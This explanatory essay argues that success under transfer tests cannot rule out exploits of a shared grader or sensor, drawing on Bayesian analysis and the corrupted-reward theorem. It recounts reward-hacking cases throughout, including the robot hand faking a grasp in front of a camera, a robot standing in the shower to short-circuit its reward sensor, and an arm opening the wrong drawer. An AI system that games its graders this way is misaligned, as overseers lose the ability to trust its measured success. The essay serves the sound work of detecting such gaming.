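# Why a behavior that transfers across environments may still exploit a shared grader or sensor

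## How transfer to new environments is used to clear a behavior, and what it leaves fixed

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the system so that it takes highly rewarded actions more often. The result is a policy, a rule that determines what the system does based on what it observes. Engineers train walking robots, game-playing programs and language models this way.

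To reward a robot for picking up a cup, someone must build a chain of parts that turns what happened into a number. A camera films the arm, a program or a person judges whether the gripper holds the cup, and code converts the judgment into a reward. The whole chain is the reward channel, and the part that judges success is the grader. The number the chain produces is the observed reward. The true reward is how well the behavior does what the designers wanted.

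In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained systems on a learned grader, a neural network that predicts which of two short video clips a judge would prefer. When they collected the judgments only at the start of training, the network captured only part of the goal. On the video game Pong, the system then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long volleys.

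An unexpected behavior can earn a high score legitimately. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes from researchers who breed programs and simulated creatures by selecting the highest scorers. One team searched for ways a six-legged robot could walk with its feet touching the ground for various shares of the time. They thought zero percent was impossible until a simulated robot found a legitimate solution by flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows. By contrast, *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one but just turned the red block over, because the reward depended on the height of that block's bottom face. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to tell the desirable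 ones from the undesirable.

In a transfer test, developers change the environment (the task, scene, physics or codebase in which the system acts) and check whether the behavior still works. They reason that a real skill should survive a change in incidental details, while a trick that depends on a flaw in one environment should fail.

### Where the test works

The best cases for the test come from simulated physics. In the 1990s Karl Sims bred virtual creatures made of connected blocks, selecting them for how well they moved. When he selected for swimming, some creatures twitched small body parts very fast. The simulator crudely approximated motion in discrete steps, so errors accumulated during fast movement and the creatures gained energy from nowhere. When he selected for jumping, creatures knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw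 them into the air. These tricks disappeared after the simulator was patched, and Lehman and colleagues report that the creatures then evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

Nick Cheney and colleagues later encountered an indirect exploit of this kind. To save computation, their simulator took longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Selection favored creatures of only a few cells, whose lowest cells sank into the ground during the long steps before the simulator registered a collision. The physics engine then pushed those cells back out, and the creatures vibrated across the floor. The team increased the damping on ground contact, raised the minimum body size and changed the time-step calculation.

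In these cases the measurement was accurate. The creature did cover the distance, but a fault in the environment made that way of moving possible. Correcting the fault removed both the movement and the score it earned.

Robotics researchers meet the same problem when they move a controller from a simulator to a machine, and they call the difference the reality gap. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, optimized the gait of a four-legged robot in simulation, scoring each gait by the distance covered in ten seconds. Over ten runs the best gaits averaged 1,294 mm in the simulator and 411 mm on the real robot. Their explanation was that an optimization algorithm has no reason to avoid badly modeled physics if the errors raise the score. Simulator faults are not a thing of the past either. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) documents a robot benchmark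 whose physics engine ejected objects at up to 21.8 meters per second, and at 1.39 once the auditors limited how fast the engine may push overlapping objects apart. (There the fault mostly hurt the robot: without the affected episodes, one policy's success rate rose from 90.8% to 93.0%.)

A failed transfer is weaker evidence of cheating than these stories suggest. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. It did this perfectly, but only at the temperature of his laboratory, and it relied on manufacturing quirks of that chip. The circuit would fail a transfer test, yet it did the job it was evolved to do. A failed transfer shows that the behavior depends on something in the old environment, which may or may not be a flaw that the designers would object to.

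### Training under many kinds of physics at once

Dynamics randomization builds the transfer test into training. The developer varies the simulator's physics from one episode to the next, so that learning the errors of any single simulator doesn't help the policy much. Peng and colleagues (2017) did this in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* for a robot arm that pushes a puck to a target on a table. They randomized 95 physical parameters. The mass of each arm segment ranged from a quarter to four times its default value, the friction of the puck ranged from 0.1 to 5, and the height of the table varied within a four-centimeter range. They also varied the delay between actions and added noise to the readings the policy acted on.

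In symbols, the policy π should maximize

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim \rho}\big[R(\pi, \mu)\big]$$

where R(π, μ) is the total reward that the policy collects in an episode, on average, under the physics μ:

$$R(\pi, \mu) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s_0, a_0) + r(s_1, a_1) + \dots \;\big|\; \pi, \mu\big]$$

Here μ is one setting of the physical parameters, ρ is the distribution from which the developer draws it, and r is the reward for taking action a in state s. μ affects which states the policy reaches but does not appear in r. Training discourages a trick that works under only one setting of μ, because its average reward is low, but a trick that collects r under every setting still gets as much reward as before.

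The method works well for its intended purpose. A simple network without memory, trained without randomization, failed all ten trials on the real arm. The same kind of network trained with randomization succeeded in about two thirds of twelve trials, and a network with memory succeeded in 89% of 28. The trials were few, but the differences are large. When the researchers stuck a packet of chips to the underside of the puck, which changed how it slid, the success rate stayed at about 90%. *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion* (2020) found a similar pattern on a two-legged robot, where controllers trained with randomization transferred consistently to the hardware and those trained without it did not.

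### What changes and what stays

Between them, tests of this family vary a great deal:

- physical properties such as friction, mass, damping and delay
- appearance, such as lighting and textures
- the objects, their positions and the layout of the scene
- the task itself, or the wording of the instruction
- the whole simulator, when the policy moves to a real robot

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes LIBERO-PRO, a robot manipulation benchmark that covers several of these. It starts from standard tasks and changes the objects, positions, instruction wording, task or environment.

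The reward channel usually stays the same when the environment changes. The puck counts as delivered if it lies within a set distance of the target, whatever its friction. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points this out for robot benchmarks. Earlier audits changed the tasks or the physics and measured the effect with the benchmarks' own success checkers, the short programs that decide whether an episode counts as a success. Those audits assumed the checkers were right. Song and colleagues held the task and the simulator fixed and examined the checkers. One checker returned success for a gripper that stopped above a bell it was supposed to press and never touched it. This is a fault in the grader, and it doesn't show that the policy learned to exploit it. But a study that varied the lighting or the table and kept that checker would have counted the same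 miss as a success each time.

The older anecdotes contain the same kind of fault. When Sims first tried to breed walking creatures, he scored them by their average ground velocity over ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, some with an added somersault. Changing the physics would not have helped, because tall things fall in any world with gravity. Sims fixed the scoring instead, by giving each creature time to settle before its movement counted. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump and first scored them by the greatest height their center of gravity reached, which favored tall towers. He then measured how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. This produced a long pole with a heavy head, which toppled over and swung its foot into the air.

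The environment and the reward channel are not always separate, and some transfer tests unintentionally change both. In the simulator, Peng and colleagues could read the puck's position from the program's state. On the real arm they tracked the puck with a motion-capture system, so the rule stayed the same but the sensor changed. Mouret and colleagues also used motion capture to follow their walking robot. Both instruments measured something very close to what the designers wanted to know, which was where the puck was and how far the robot had gone. This gives the results much of their credibility, which they would lack if the researchers had judged success from a single video. Some developers also randomize camera placement to make a policy robust to changes in what it sees. This leaves the grader's view unchanged if the camera feeds only the policy, but it alters the reward channel as well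 as the scene if the grader uses that camera too.

### The hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post that accompanied human-feedback research by Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. A person compared pairs of one- or two-second clips from a camera view of the scene and picked the better clip in each pair. A neural network learned to predict those choices, and its predictions served as the reward. The hand ended up between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping it, and the evaluators mistook this for a real grasp.

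Suppose the developers had noticed only the high score and had run an ordinary transfer test. OpenAI describes no such test, but the results follow from the geometry. Doubling the object's mass would make no difference because the hand never lifts it, and making its surface slippery would make no difference because the fingers never touch it. If the developers repainted the table or moved the object a little to the left, the policy could still put the hand on the line between the camera and the object, as long as it could find that line, and the picture would again look like a grasp. A real grasp might score worse on these tests because heavy and slippery objects are hard to hold, so on the score alone, the fake grasp could appear more robust.

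A single picture carries little information about depth, because everything on the line from the lens to the object lands on the same spot in the image. A second camera at the side would show depth without any change to the physics. If the hand floats 20 cm in front of the object, the side view shows the gap, and an evaluator who sees both pictures will not call it a grasp. OpenAI also changed what the evaluators saw, by adding thick white lines to the scene so that they could judge depth. With either change, a policy that trains further against the improved view may still find another pose that looks right but isn't.

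### Score, behavior and outcome

When a developer reports that a behavior "transferred", the word can refer to the score (the reward channel registers success in the new environment), the behavior (the system acts similarly there) or the true outcome (what the designers wanted happens there). People seldom distinguish the three, probably because they usually occur together, but in the cases above they don't.

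| Case | Change | Behavior | Score | True outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitching swimmer | Physics patched | No longer moves the creature | Falls | Absent |
| Thompson's circuit | Different temperature | No longer separates the signals | Falls | Lost, though real in the laboratory |
| Puck pushing, trained with randomization | Simulator to real arm | Continues | Stays high | Puck reaches the target |
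| Hand in front of the camera (thought experiment) | Heavier or more slippery object | Continues | Stays high | No grasp, before or after |

Someone who sees only the scores cannot tell the swimmer from the circuit, or the puck from the hand. Watching the behavior helps if the observer has a better view than the grader had. The score can also drop even when the behavior still achieves the intended outcome. One checker that Song and colleagues examined rejected a stapler that the robot had placed correctly on its mat, because it was five degrees off an angle that the instruction never mentioned.

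The usual formal description of transfer has the same blind spot. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, define the performance gap of a policy as the absolute difference between its expected total reward in simulation and in reality,

$$G_{\text{perf}} = \left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right|$$

and they compute both terms with one reward function, which they take to encode the task. If a developer fills in the observed reward instead, a policy that earns the same false positives in both places has a gap of zero. By this measure it has transferred perfectly. Their account of the reality gap consists mainly of differences in dynamics and perception. *Physical AI* (2026) adds a separate entry for the success criterion, with the symptom that episodes count as successes in simulation and fail in reality. The diagnostic it recommends is to audit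 the criterion against physical outcomes, and that requires some way of seeing the outcome other than the criterion itself.

A transfer test that measures success only through the original grader or sensor can show that scores are consistent across environments, but not that they match what happened. How much confidence additional environments should add depends on how likely an exploit was to pass in them. Moving to a real robot doesn't settle the matter by itself. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm against a visual grader that gave high scores for opening the wrong drawer, and the behavior transferred to the physical arm.

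## How much evidence success in new environments provides

A developer can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a successful transfer test should change her mind. She starts by giving each possible explanation of the behavior a probability, called its prior. She then multiplies each prior by the probability of the test result if that explanation is true, and rescales the products to add up to one, which gives her updated probabilities.

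### Three explanations for a high score

Suppose a system has found an unexpected way to score well. The behavior may be a legitimate solution (L). It may be an environment-specific exploit (E), which depends on a flaw found in one environment only, such as a physics bug. Or it may be a shared-channel exploit (C), which depends on a flaw in a reward channel that all the tested environments have in common. Let T stand for the result that the behavior also scores well in a new environment, according to the original grader. Then

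$$P(L \mid T) = \frac{P(T \mid L)\,P(L)}{P(T \mid L)\,P(L) + P(T \mid E)\,P(E) + P(T \mid C)\,P(C)}$$

The following numbers are illustrative and have not been measured. Suppose the prior probabilities are .70 for a legitimate solution, .20 for an environment-specific exploit and .10 for a shared-channel exploit. A legitimate solution scores well in a new environment with probability .9, and an environment-specific exploit does so with probability .1. A shared-channel exploit also scores well with probability .9, because the new environment uses the same flawed grader. After one success, multiplying each prior by the matching probability of scoring well gives .63, .02 and .09. Dividing these by their sum, .74, gives posterior probabilities of .85, .03 and .12.

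| Successes in new environments | Legitimate solution | Environment-specific exploit | Shared-channel exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .700 | .200 | .100 |
| 1 | .851 | .027 | .122 |
| 2 | .872 | .003 | .125 |
| 3 | .875 | less than .001 | .125 |

The first success does most of the work, since it nearly rules out the environment-specific exploit. The other two explanations divide the freed probability between them in the ratio they had before, which was 7 to 1. The ratio of two probabilities is called the odds, and after n successes, each independent of the others once the explanation is fixed, the odds are

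$$\frac{P(L \mid T_1, \dots, T_n)}{P(C \mid T_1, \dots, T_n)} = \frac{P(L)}{P(C)} \left( \frac{P(T \mid L)}{P(T \mid C)} \right)^{n}$$

The fraction in the large brackets is the likelihood ratio. Here it is .9/.9, or 1, so the odds stay at 7 to 1 for any number n of new environments. The probability of a legitimate solution therefore cannot rise above .70/(.70 + .10), or .875.

A transfer test provides more evidence when an environment-specific exploit was more likely at the start. Training with dynamics randomization already discourages most of those exploits. If their prior probability is then only .02, and the rest is still divided 7 to 1 between legitimate solutions and exploits of the shared grader or sensor, the probability of a legitimate solution starts at about .858, and further transfer tests can raise it by less than two percentage points. A developer with good reason to suspect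 a physics bug gains much more from the test.

In this example, a failure in the new environment would be more informative than a success. It would lower the probability of a legitimate solution from .70 to .27 and raise that of an environment-specific exploit to .69. These figures depend on real skills usually transferring. If real skills transferred only half the time, as might be true of something like Thompson's temperature-sensitive circuit, a failure would lower the probability of a legitimate solution only to .65.

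### When success counts against the behavior

So far we have assumed that the exploit and the real skill transfer equally well. But the exploit may transfer more reliably, as with the hand in front of the camera. Suppose, again for illustration, that a real skill succeeds in a new environment with probability .6 and a shared-channel exploit with probability .95. Each success then multiplies the odds in favor of a real skill by .6/.95, or about .63, and five independent successes reduce them from 7 to about 0.7.

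| Successes | Legitimate solution | Shared-channel exploit | Odds of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .70 | .10 | 7.0 |
| 1 | .79 | .18 | 4.4 |
| 2 | .73 | .26 | 2.8 |
| 3 | .64 | .36 | 1.8 |
| 4 | .53 | .47 | 1.1 |
| 5 | .41 | .59 | 0.7 |

The probability of a legitimate solution rises at first, because the first success rules out most environment-specific exploits, which still have a .1 probability of transferring. The probability of a legitimate solution then falls, and after three successes it is lower than before any test.

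*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyzes this pattern in other fields, where many measurements may share a hidden fault. Its first example is a Roman pot dug up in Britain. To find out whether the pot was made there, a laboratory tests it for a trace element found in British clay, and repeats the test because it errs 30% of the time. But one pot in a hundred comes from a maker who added the element during production, and such a pot tests positive 90% of the time wherever it was made. The probability that the pot is British rises until the fifth positive result in a row, then falls back toward 50%. A test that errs so often should have produced a negative by then, so a long run of positives suggests that the maker added the element.

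They found the same effect in police line-ups. They drew on experiments in which witnesses picked out a guilty suspect 52% of the time, and estimated that witnesses would pick an innocent one about 13% of the time. They assumed that a badly run line-up makes 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. If one line-up in a hundred is biased like this and the suspect is as likely guilty as innocent beforehand, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. Even if only one in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous identifications are weaker evidence than three.

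The probability of a legitimate solution can fall further than the probability that the pot is British. A contaminated pot may still be British, so that probability levels off at one half. A shared-channel exploit is by definition not legitimate, so if it transfers better than the skill does, the probability of a legitimate solution falls toward zero as successes accumulate.

A mixed record can then be more reassuring than a perfect one. With the same numbers, four successes and one failure leave the odds at 8.9 to 1 in favor of the legitimate solution, because the legitimate solution is eight times as likely as the exploit to produce a failure. Gunn and colleagues point to a rule with similar logic in ancient Jewish law, under which the high court, the Sanhedrin, acquitted a defendant if its judges condemned him unanimously.

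The odds in the table fall steeply because successes in different environments are treated as independent. Suppose instead that each skill or exploit works either in every new environment or in none, and that 60% of real skills and 95% of exploits work in all of them. The developer then learns nothing more from a second success, and the odds stay at 4.4 after five. Real cases probably lie between these extremes. For example, a controller that tolerates a heavy puck is more likely than average to tolerate a slippery one.

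The evidence that exploits transfer better than the intended behavior is weak. In the drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues, policies trained against the visual grader opened the right drawer in about 27% of simulated runs and 17.5% of robot trials. They opened a wrong drawer in about 25% of simulated runs and 24.2% of robot trials. The ratios of robot to simulated rates are close to 0.6 for the right drawer and 0.95 for a wrong one. But the uncertainty intervals are wide, the robot trials covered only some of the trained policies, and for the policy before this training, both rates were lower on the robot than in simulation.

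There is a theoretical reason to expect such a difference, at least in systems trained on many tasks. The online post *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to compare behavior that earns reward without considering it with reasoning that aims at the reward itself. In the model, more varied training makes reward-directed reasoning more likely to emerge, even if it was rare at the start. This is plausibly because a strategy aimed at the reward can work in every task, while a skill learned for one task helps mainly with that task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could eventually replace guesses about these effects with estimates.

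### What a new test has to differ in

Scientists face the general version of this problem whenever they try to confirm a result by several methods. Philosophers of science call a result robust if different methods support it, but they disagree about how the methods must differ.

*Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (Schupbach, 2018) argues that a new means of detecting a result adds support for a hypothesis when it can distinguish that hypothesis from a rival that earlier tests had not ruled out. The paper's main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He first suspected the unusual shape of that plant's pollen, and ruled this out by observing other pollens. He also ruled out a vital force in living matter by observing the same motion in powdered minerals. Later experimenters varied the liquid, the container and the lighting.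 Each experiment was nearly identical to the one before it, but each eliminated a remaining explanation, until the physicist Jean Perrin could conclude that the motion came from movements within the liquid.

Schupbach also derives how much a hypothesis gains. Suppose the hypothesis H, its rival H′ and everything else currently have the probabilities h, h′ and k, and that H and H′ cannot both be true. If H makes the new result nearly certain, H′ makes it nearly impossible, and the remaining possibilities give it probability q, then the new probability of H is approximately

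$$\frac{h}{h + qk}$$

The rival's share h′ is no longer in the denominator, so a more plausible rival means a larger gain. In this section's first example, the environment-specific exploit is the rival and the shared-channel exploit is everything else. With h = .70, k = .10 and q = 1, the formula gives .875, the same ceiling as before. Once the environment-specific exploit has been ruled out, there is no rival left for another new environment to rule out.

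On this account, the size of a change is a poor guide to how much evidence success after it provides. Success after adding a second camera can be stronger evidence than success after moving from a simulator to a real robot.

*Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) describes cases in which several lines of evidence are not independent because they all rely on one doubtful step, called an inferential bottleneck. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists reported a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. They had seen it with both electron and light microscopes and after fixing the cells in several ways, but the observations relied on a shared technique for preparing the samples. Most scientists now think that the preparation created the structure.

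A conclusion can be true even when all the evidence for it depends on one questionable source. In 1944 Avery, MacLeod and McCarty offered six kinds of evidence that DNA is the substance that can transform one type of bacterium into another. Critics objected that all six relied on the same purified sample, which might have contained up to 5% protein without anyone detecting it. The objection was fair, but the substance was DNA. Similarly, a behavior that a doubtful grader has approved in twenty environments may be legitimate, but the approvals don't establish that it is.

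Stegenga and Menon prove that two pieces of evidence together support a hypothesis more than either does alone if each supports it separately and the two are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. In the first example, the successes are not independent when the hypothesis is false. If the behavior is not legitimate, the chance of a first success is .37, but after one success the chance of another rises to .75, because the first success makes it more likely that the flaw is in the shared channel. A developer who treated five successes as independent would calculate a 99.5% probability that the solution is legitimate, when the correct figure is 87.5%.

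They add that a shared assumption does no harm if it is nearly certain. This is why motion capture made the puck-pushing results credible. If the prior probability of a shared-channel exploit is one in a thousand rather than one in ten, and the legitimate solution again starts at .70, the ceiling on the legitimate solution's probability rises from .875 to .999.

Even when two reports come from separate instruments, each can support a conclusion on its own while the two together count against it. In one invented case, a nurse reports that a patient is receiving one drug, and a machine reports that he is receiving another. Either drug alone would help him, but together they form a lethal toxin.

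### Objections to Schupbach's account

Schupbach meant his account to cover theoretical models as well as experiments, and critics have attacked its application to models. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts that the account fits experiments such as Perrin's. She argues that it fails for a large class of cases in which several models with incompatible assumptions agree, as climate models often do, and scientists want to conclude that the result holds in the real world. For example, the fact that a disease will die out explains why a computer model shows it dying out only if the model is adequate for the question, just as a person's weight explains the reading on a scale only if the scale works.

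The point about the scale applies to rewards. A real grasp explains a high score only if we assume the grader scores this kind of behavior correctly, and a shared-channel exploit violates that assumption.

Harris illustrates her argument with two rooms of possible witnesses to a murder. In Room A, at most one person saw the crime, and the people answer independently. If they all name the same suspect, the detective should become more confident, because the real witness, whoever that is, probably named that suspect. Schupbach's account can't explain why, because the hypothesis that they are all truthful witnesses is impossible. In Room B, either everyone saw the crime or nobody did, and they have all committed to giving the same answer either way. After the first answer, the detective learns nothing from asking the others.

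Reusing one grader in many environments resembles Room B whenever the exploit and the real skill would both pass. Room A shows that agreement can count as evidence without meeting Schupbach's conditions. That weakens the account as a general theory of robustness, but it gives little reason to trust a transfer test with a shared grader, where the answers come from the same source.

Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, objects to a different part of the account, the requirement that the favored hypothesis make the new result nearly certain. He argues that in modeling, a scientist can be nearly certain that a result will survive a changed assumption only if she already believed the assumption didn't matter, in which case she learns almost nothing from the test. Robustness is informative when there was real doubt about whether the changed assumption produced the result.

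His objection concerns derivations from models, and he treats experiments separately. The Bayesian argument for transfer tests also doesn't require near certainty. It used probabilities of .9 and .1, and would work with .6 and .3, but would need more tests. But his advice about doubt does apply to transfer tests. If nobody seriously suspected that the color of the table produced the score, repainting the table is a wasted test, and even fifty such tests are close to worthless.

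### Invariance and features that never vary

Statisticians have a formal method for learning from several environments, and it has a matching limit. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, want to find which of many measured variables directly cause a target variable. They collect data in several environments, such as an undisturbed system and one in which an experimenter has interfered with some of the variables. In the simplest version, they assume that in every environment e

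$$Y^e = \mu + X^e \gamma^* + \varepsilon^e$$

where Y is the target, X holds the candidate causes, μ is a constant, the coefficients γ* are nonzero only for the true causes, and the random error ε has the same distribution everywhere. The distribution of X may change from one environment to the next, but the rule that connects the true causes to the target may not.

The method goes through every possible set of candidates and tests whether that set predicts the target by the same rule in all environments. It discards the sets that fail. It then reports only the variables that appear in every surviving set:

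$$\hat{S} = \bigcap \{\, S : \text{the data do not reject invariance for } S \,\}$$

If the environments do not differ, a misleading variable passes the test as easily as a true cause. With a single environment and normally distributed data, every set of candidate causes passes. These sets have no variable in common, so the method reports no causes. Adding environments can only help it identify more causes, but environments that repeat the old conditions do not change the result.

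Suppose a robot has to hold an object, and there is a reliable record of whether it did. Two candidate predictors of that record are contact between the fingers and the object, and the appearance of a grasp in the camera image. If the camera is in the same place in every environment and that appearance always relates to holding in the same way, both candidates may predict the record equally well. Moving the camera in some environments changes this relationship, so appearance alone no longer predicts holding consistently across environments. Varying the friction or weight of the object may not rule appearance out.

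When two explanations have both held up in every environment, the method of Peters and colleagues selects neither. The usual reading of a transfer test is less cautious, because a developer who declares the behavior legitimate has chosen one of the two explanations.

The method also assumes that nobody interferes with the target itself. If the target is the observed reward, changing the grader breaks this assumption because it changes the rule that produces the reward. If the grader stays the same, even a flawless analysis would find only the causes of the score, which for a staged grasp include how the picture looks.

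### When a change is diagnostic

A test of whether a behavior exploits the shared channel needs a likelihood ratio far from 1. A change to the environment or the reward channel can provide such a test if it makes the grader stop scoring the exploit as a success while genuine successes still pass.

Both halves of the criterion matter. The table uses illustrative probabilities to compare four changes. Each comparison starts from odds of 7 to 1 in favor of a legitimate solution over a shared-channel exploit.

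| Change | Legitimate solution passes | Exploit passes | Odds after a pass | Odds after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New environment, sturdy skill | .90 | .90 | 7 | 7 |
| New environment, fragile skill | .60 | .95 | 4.4 | 56 |
| Second camera at the side | .90 | .10 | 63 | 0.8 |
| Lens covered | .05 | .05 | 7 | 7 |

Covering the lens removes the reward for real success as well as for the exploit, so the result is uninformative. A much stricter grader can have the same defect. Of the changes in the table, only the side camera makes a pass good evidence of a legitimate solution. Failing that test does not by itself show that the behavior is an exploit, because the prior favored a real solution and the new view will sometimes reject a good grasp. A failure lowers the odds of a real solution to slightly below even.

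The criterion applies to one exploit at a time. A side camera exposes a hand floating in front of the object but may miss a gripper holding the wrong object. A developer with no particular exploit in mind cannot know how likely an exploit is to pass, so she has to guess the grader's likely weaknesses. She can reduce the guesswork by staging fake and real successes and checking how the changed grader scores each.

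We can examine the grader's result on the original behavior in the same way. In the study by Luo and colleagues, one success test passed 89% of the runs that opened a wrong drawer and 73% of real successes. A pass from this test is therefore weak evidence that the run opened a wrong drawer rather than succeeded.

### When a new scene also changes what the grader receives

Some transfer tests change the reward channel along with the scene. New lighting, objects or tables change the images a visual grader receives, so an exploit that depends on a grader error that is sensitive to small changes in the image may fail. Success in these tests is therefore some evidence against that kind of exploit.

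Moving two objects can be enough to remove an exploit. In a cube-stacking task, Luo and colleagues found that their visual grader gave higher scores when the robot stacked the cube from one of two starting positions, largely regardless of which cube it was. Training increased wrong-cube stacks when the wrong cube started in the favored position, and eliminated them when the researchers swapped the two cubes. They trained separately for each layout, so the experiment did not test whether a finished policy transfers.

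In such cases the developer has performed a channel perturbation, a deliberate or accidental change to what the grader sees or how it judges. Its value depends on whether the grader's error depends on the thing that changed. Let d be the probability that it does. Suppose the exploit passes with probability .1 if the error depends on the change and .9 if it does not, while a legitimate solution passes with probability .9. The exploit's overall chance of passing is then

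$$P(T \mid C) = .1\,d + .9\,(1 - d)$$

If d is one half, this comes to 0.5, and one success raises the odds from 7 to 12.6. The simple argument with three hypotheses leaves out this gain. If d is one tenth, the odds rise only to about 7.7.

Repeating the same kind of change provides less evidence each time. Most exploits that depend on the lighting will fail within the first few changes of lighting, leaving mainly those that lighting doesn't affect. The odds therefore approach a new ceiling of 7/(1 − d), which is 14 if d is one half and about 7.8 if d is one tenth.

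The value of d varies greatly among the usual tests. Changing an object's mass or a surface's friction may leave the image unchanged, so d is close to zero for a grader that scores a still image. A grader that scores video might detect a difference in how the object moves. New textures and lighting change many pixels, but they help only against errors that depend on color or contrast. Moving the camera changes depth and occlusion, so d may be high for exploits that rely on a line of sight.

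A grader's error can also persist through a large change in the input. When Luo and colleagues moved from simulated to real images, their grader still scored wrong-drawer runs far above the average run. It failed to connect the instruction to the right drawer, and using real images did not correct that. Before counting a new scene as a test of the grader, a developer needs some reason to think the scene changed the feature that the suspected error depends on.

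## What learning theory says about rewards that misreport

The Bayesian ceiling depended on the assumption that an exploit of the shared channel transfers as well as a real skill. A mathematical result about reinforcement learning leads to a similar limit without assigning probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines what a system can learn about the true reward when the rewards it receives may be wrong.

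### Corrupt reward processes

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, which are the situations that can occur, and a set of actions. A transition function T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action, and a reward function gives every state a reward, here between 0 and 1. Everitt and colleagues add a corruption function C, which turns the true reward into the number that the system receives. In state s,

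$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s\big(\dot{R}(s)\big)$$

where Ṙ is the true reward and R̂ is the observed reward. C carries the subscript s because the reward channel may be accurate in one state and wrong in another. They call the whole thing a corrupt reward Markov decision process.

One of their examples is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. In the shower, C turns every true reward into 1. Another is a boat-racing game in which a trained system circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly while losing every race. The points were a poor measure of racing, though no sensor failed. In the model, both cases are states in which the observed reward is higher than the true reward.

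Most learning methods can cope with a noisy reward because random errors average out over many trials. But a corruption function can err in the same direction every time, so an agent that returns to the shower just gets another false reward of 1.

Everitt and colleagues measure a policy's performance by regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than the best policy would. Its worst-case regret is the largest regret it could have in any world the system treats as possible.

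### Two worlds with the same observations

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves a No Free Lunch theorem for a system that cannot rule out any true reward function or any way the observed reward might differ from it. Whatever policy such a system follows, its worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world. In the mirror world the true reward of every state is 1 − Ṙ(s), and the corruption function is

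$$C^-_s(x) = C_s(1 - x)$$

which undoes the reversal before doing whatever the original function did. The observed reward is therefore the same in both:

$$C^-_s\big(1 - \dot{R}(s)\big) = C_s\big(\dot{R}(s)\big) = \hat{R}(s)$$

Suppose the robot can either stand in the shower or bake cakes. The numbers are illustrative.

| Activity | Observed reward | True reward, first world | True reward, mirror world |
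|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in the shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Baking cakes | .8 | .8 | .2 |

In the first world, the shower breaks the sensor and the score for baking is correct. In the mirror world, the score for the shower is correct and the channel overstates the value of cakes. The robot receives the same numbers in both worlds, so it cannot behave differently in them. If it spends a share p of its time in the shower, it loses .8p per step in the first world and .8(1 − p) in the mirror world. At least one of these losses is always .4 or more. A robot that divides its time equally loses .4 per step in both worlds, half the worst possible loss.

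In general, let M and m be the highest and lowest expected true reward that any policy can collect over t steps in the first world. Each state's true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, so a policy with expected reward G in the first world has expected reward t − G in the mirror world, where the best policy has t − m. The policy's regrets in the two worlds are therefore M − G and G − m. They add up to M − m, so the larger is at least (M − m)/2. Applying this to the world with the greatest difference between M and m gives the theorem.

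### Why more environments do not separate the pair

The transition function T plays no part in the construction of the mirror world. Everitt and colleagues prove the theorem for one environment at a time, but this makes it easy to extend to many. Suppose a developer tests the system in n environments with the transition functions T₁ to Tₙ, and that they all share one true reward function and one corruption function. The set of states now includes every situation that can occur in any of the environments. Reversing the true reward and adjusting the corruption function once is enough for all of them, and for each environment i

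$$P(\text{record}_i \mid \dot{R}, C, T_i) = P(\text{record}_i \mid \dot{R}^-, C^-, T_i)$$

where the record is everything that the system observes. The likelihood ratio between the two worlds is therefore 1 after any number of environments. The bound on regret survives as well, since the true rewards in the two worlds now add up to nt and the rest of the argument is unchanged. Even a system that knew the physics of every environment perfectly would be no better off.

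Developers don't have to worry about the full mirror world, which reverses the value of everything, because they know the basic goal. People who build a robot hand, for example, know that they want it to grasp the object. But a transfer test also cannot tell apart two worlds that differ only in whether an unexpected behavior is a real solution or achieves nothing. The grader scores the behavior as a success in both worlds, correctly in the first and wrongly in the second. The observed rewards are therefore identical, and changing the physics does not make them differ.

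The theorem also assumes that the learner knows which state it is in and that only the true reward is hidden. A developer who sees only the scores knows less, and can't tell from them whether the hand is touching the object.

### What the result depends on

The theorem assumes that every corruption function is possible. Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising because, under this assumption, the observed reward need not be connected to the true one. Real graders are more constrained. A motion-capture system that measures how far a puck is from its target, for example, is unlikely to report a puck on the floor as delivered. Knowing such limits can let a developer rule out one of two worlds that produce the same observed reward.

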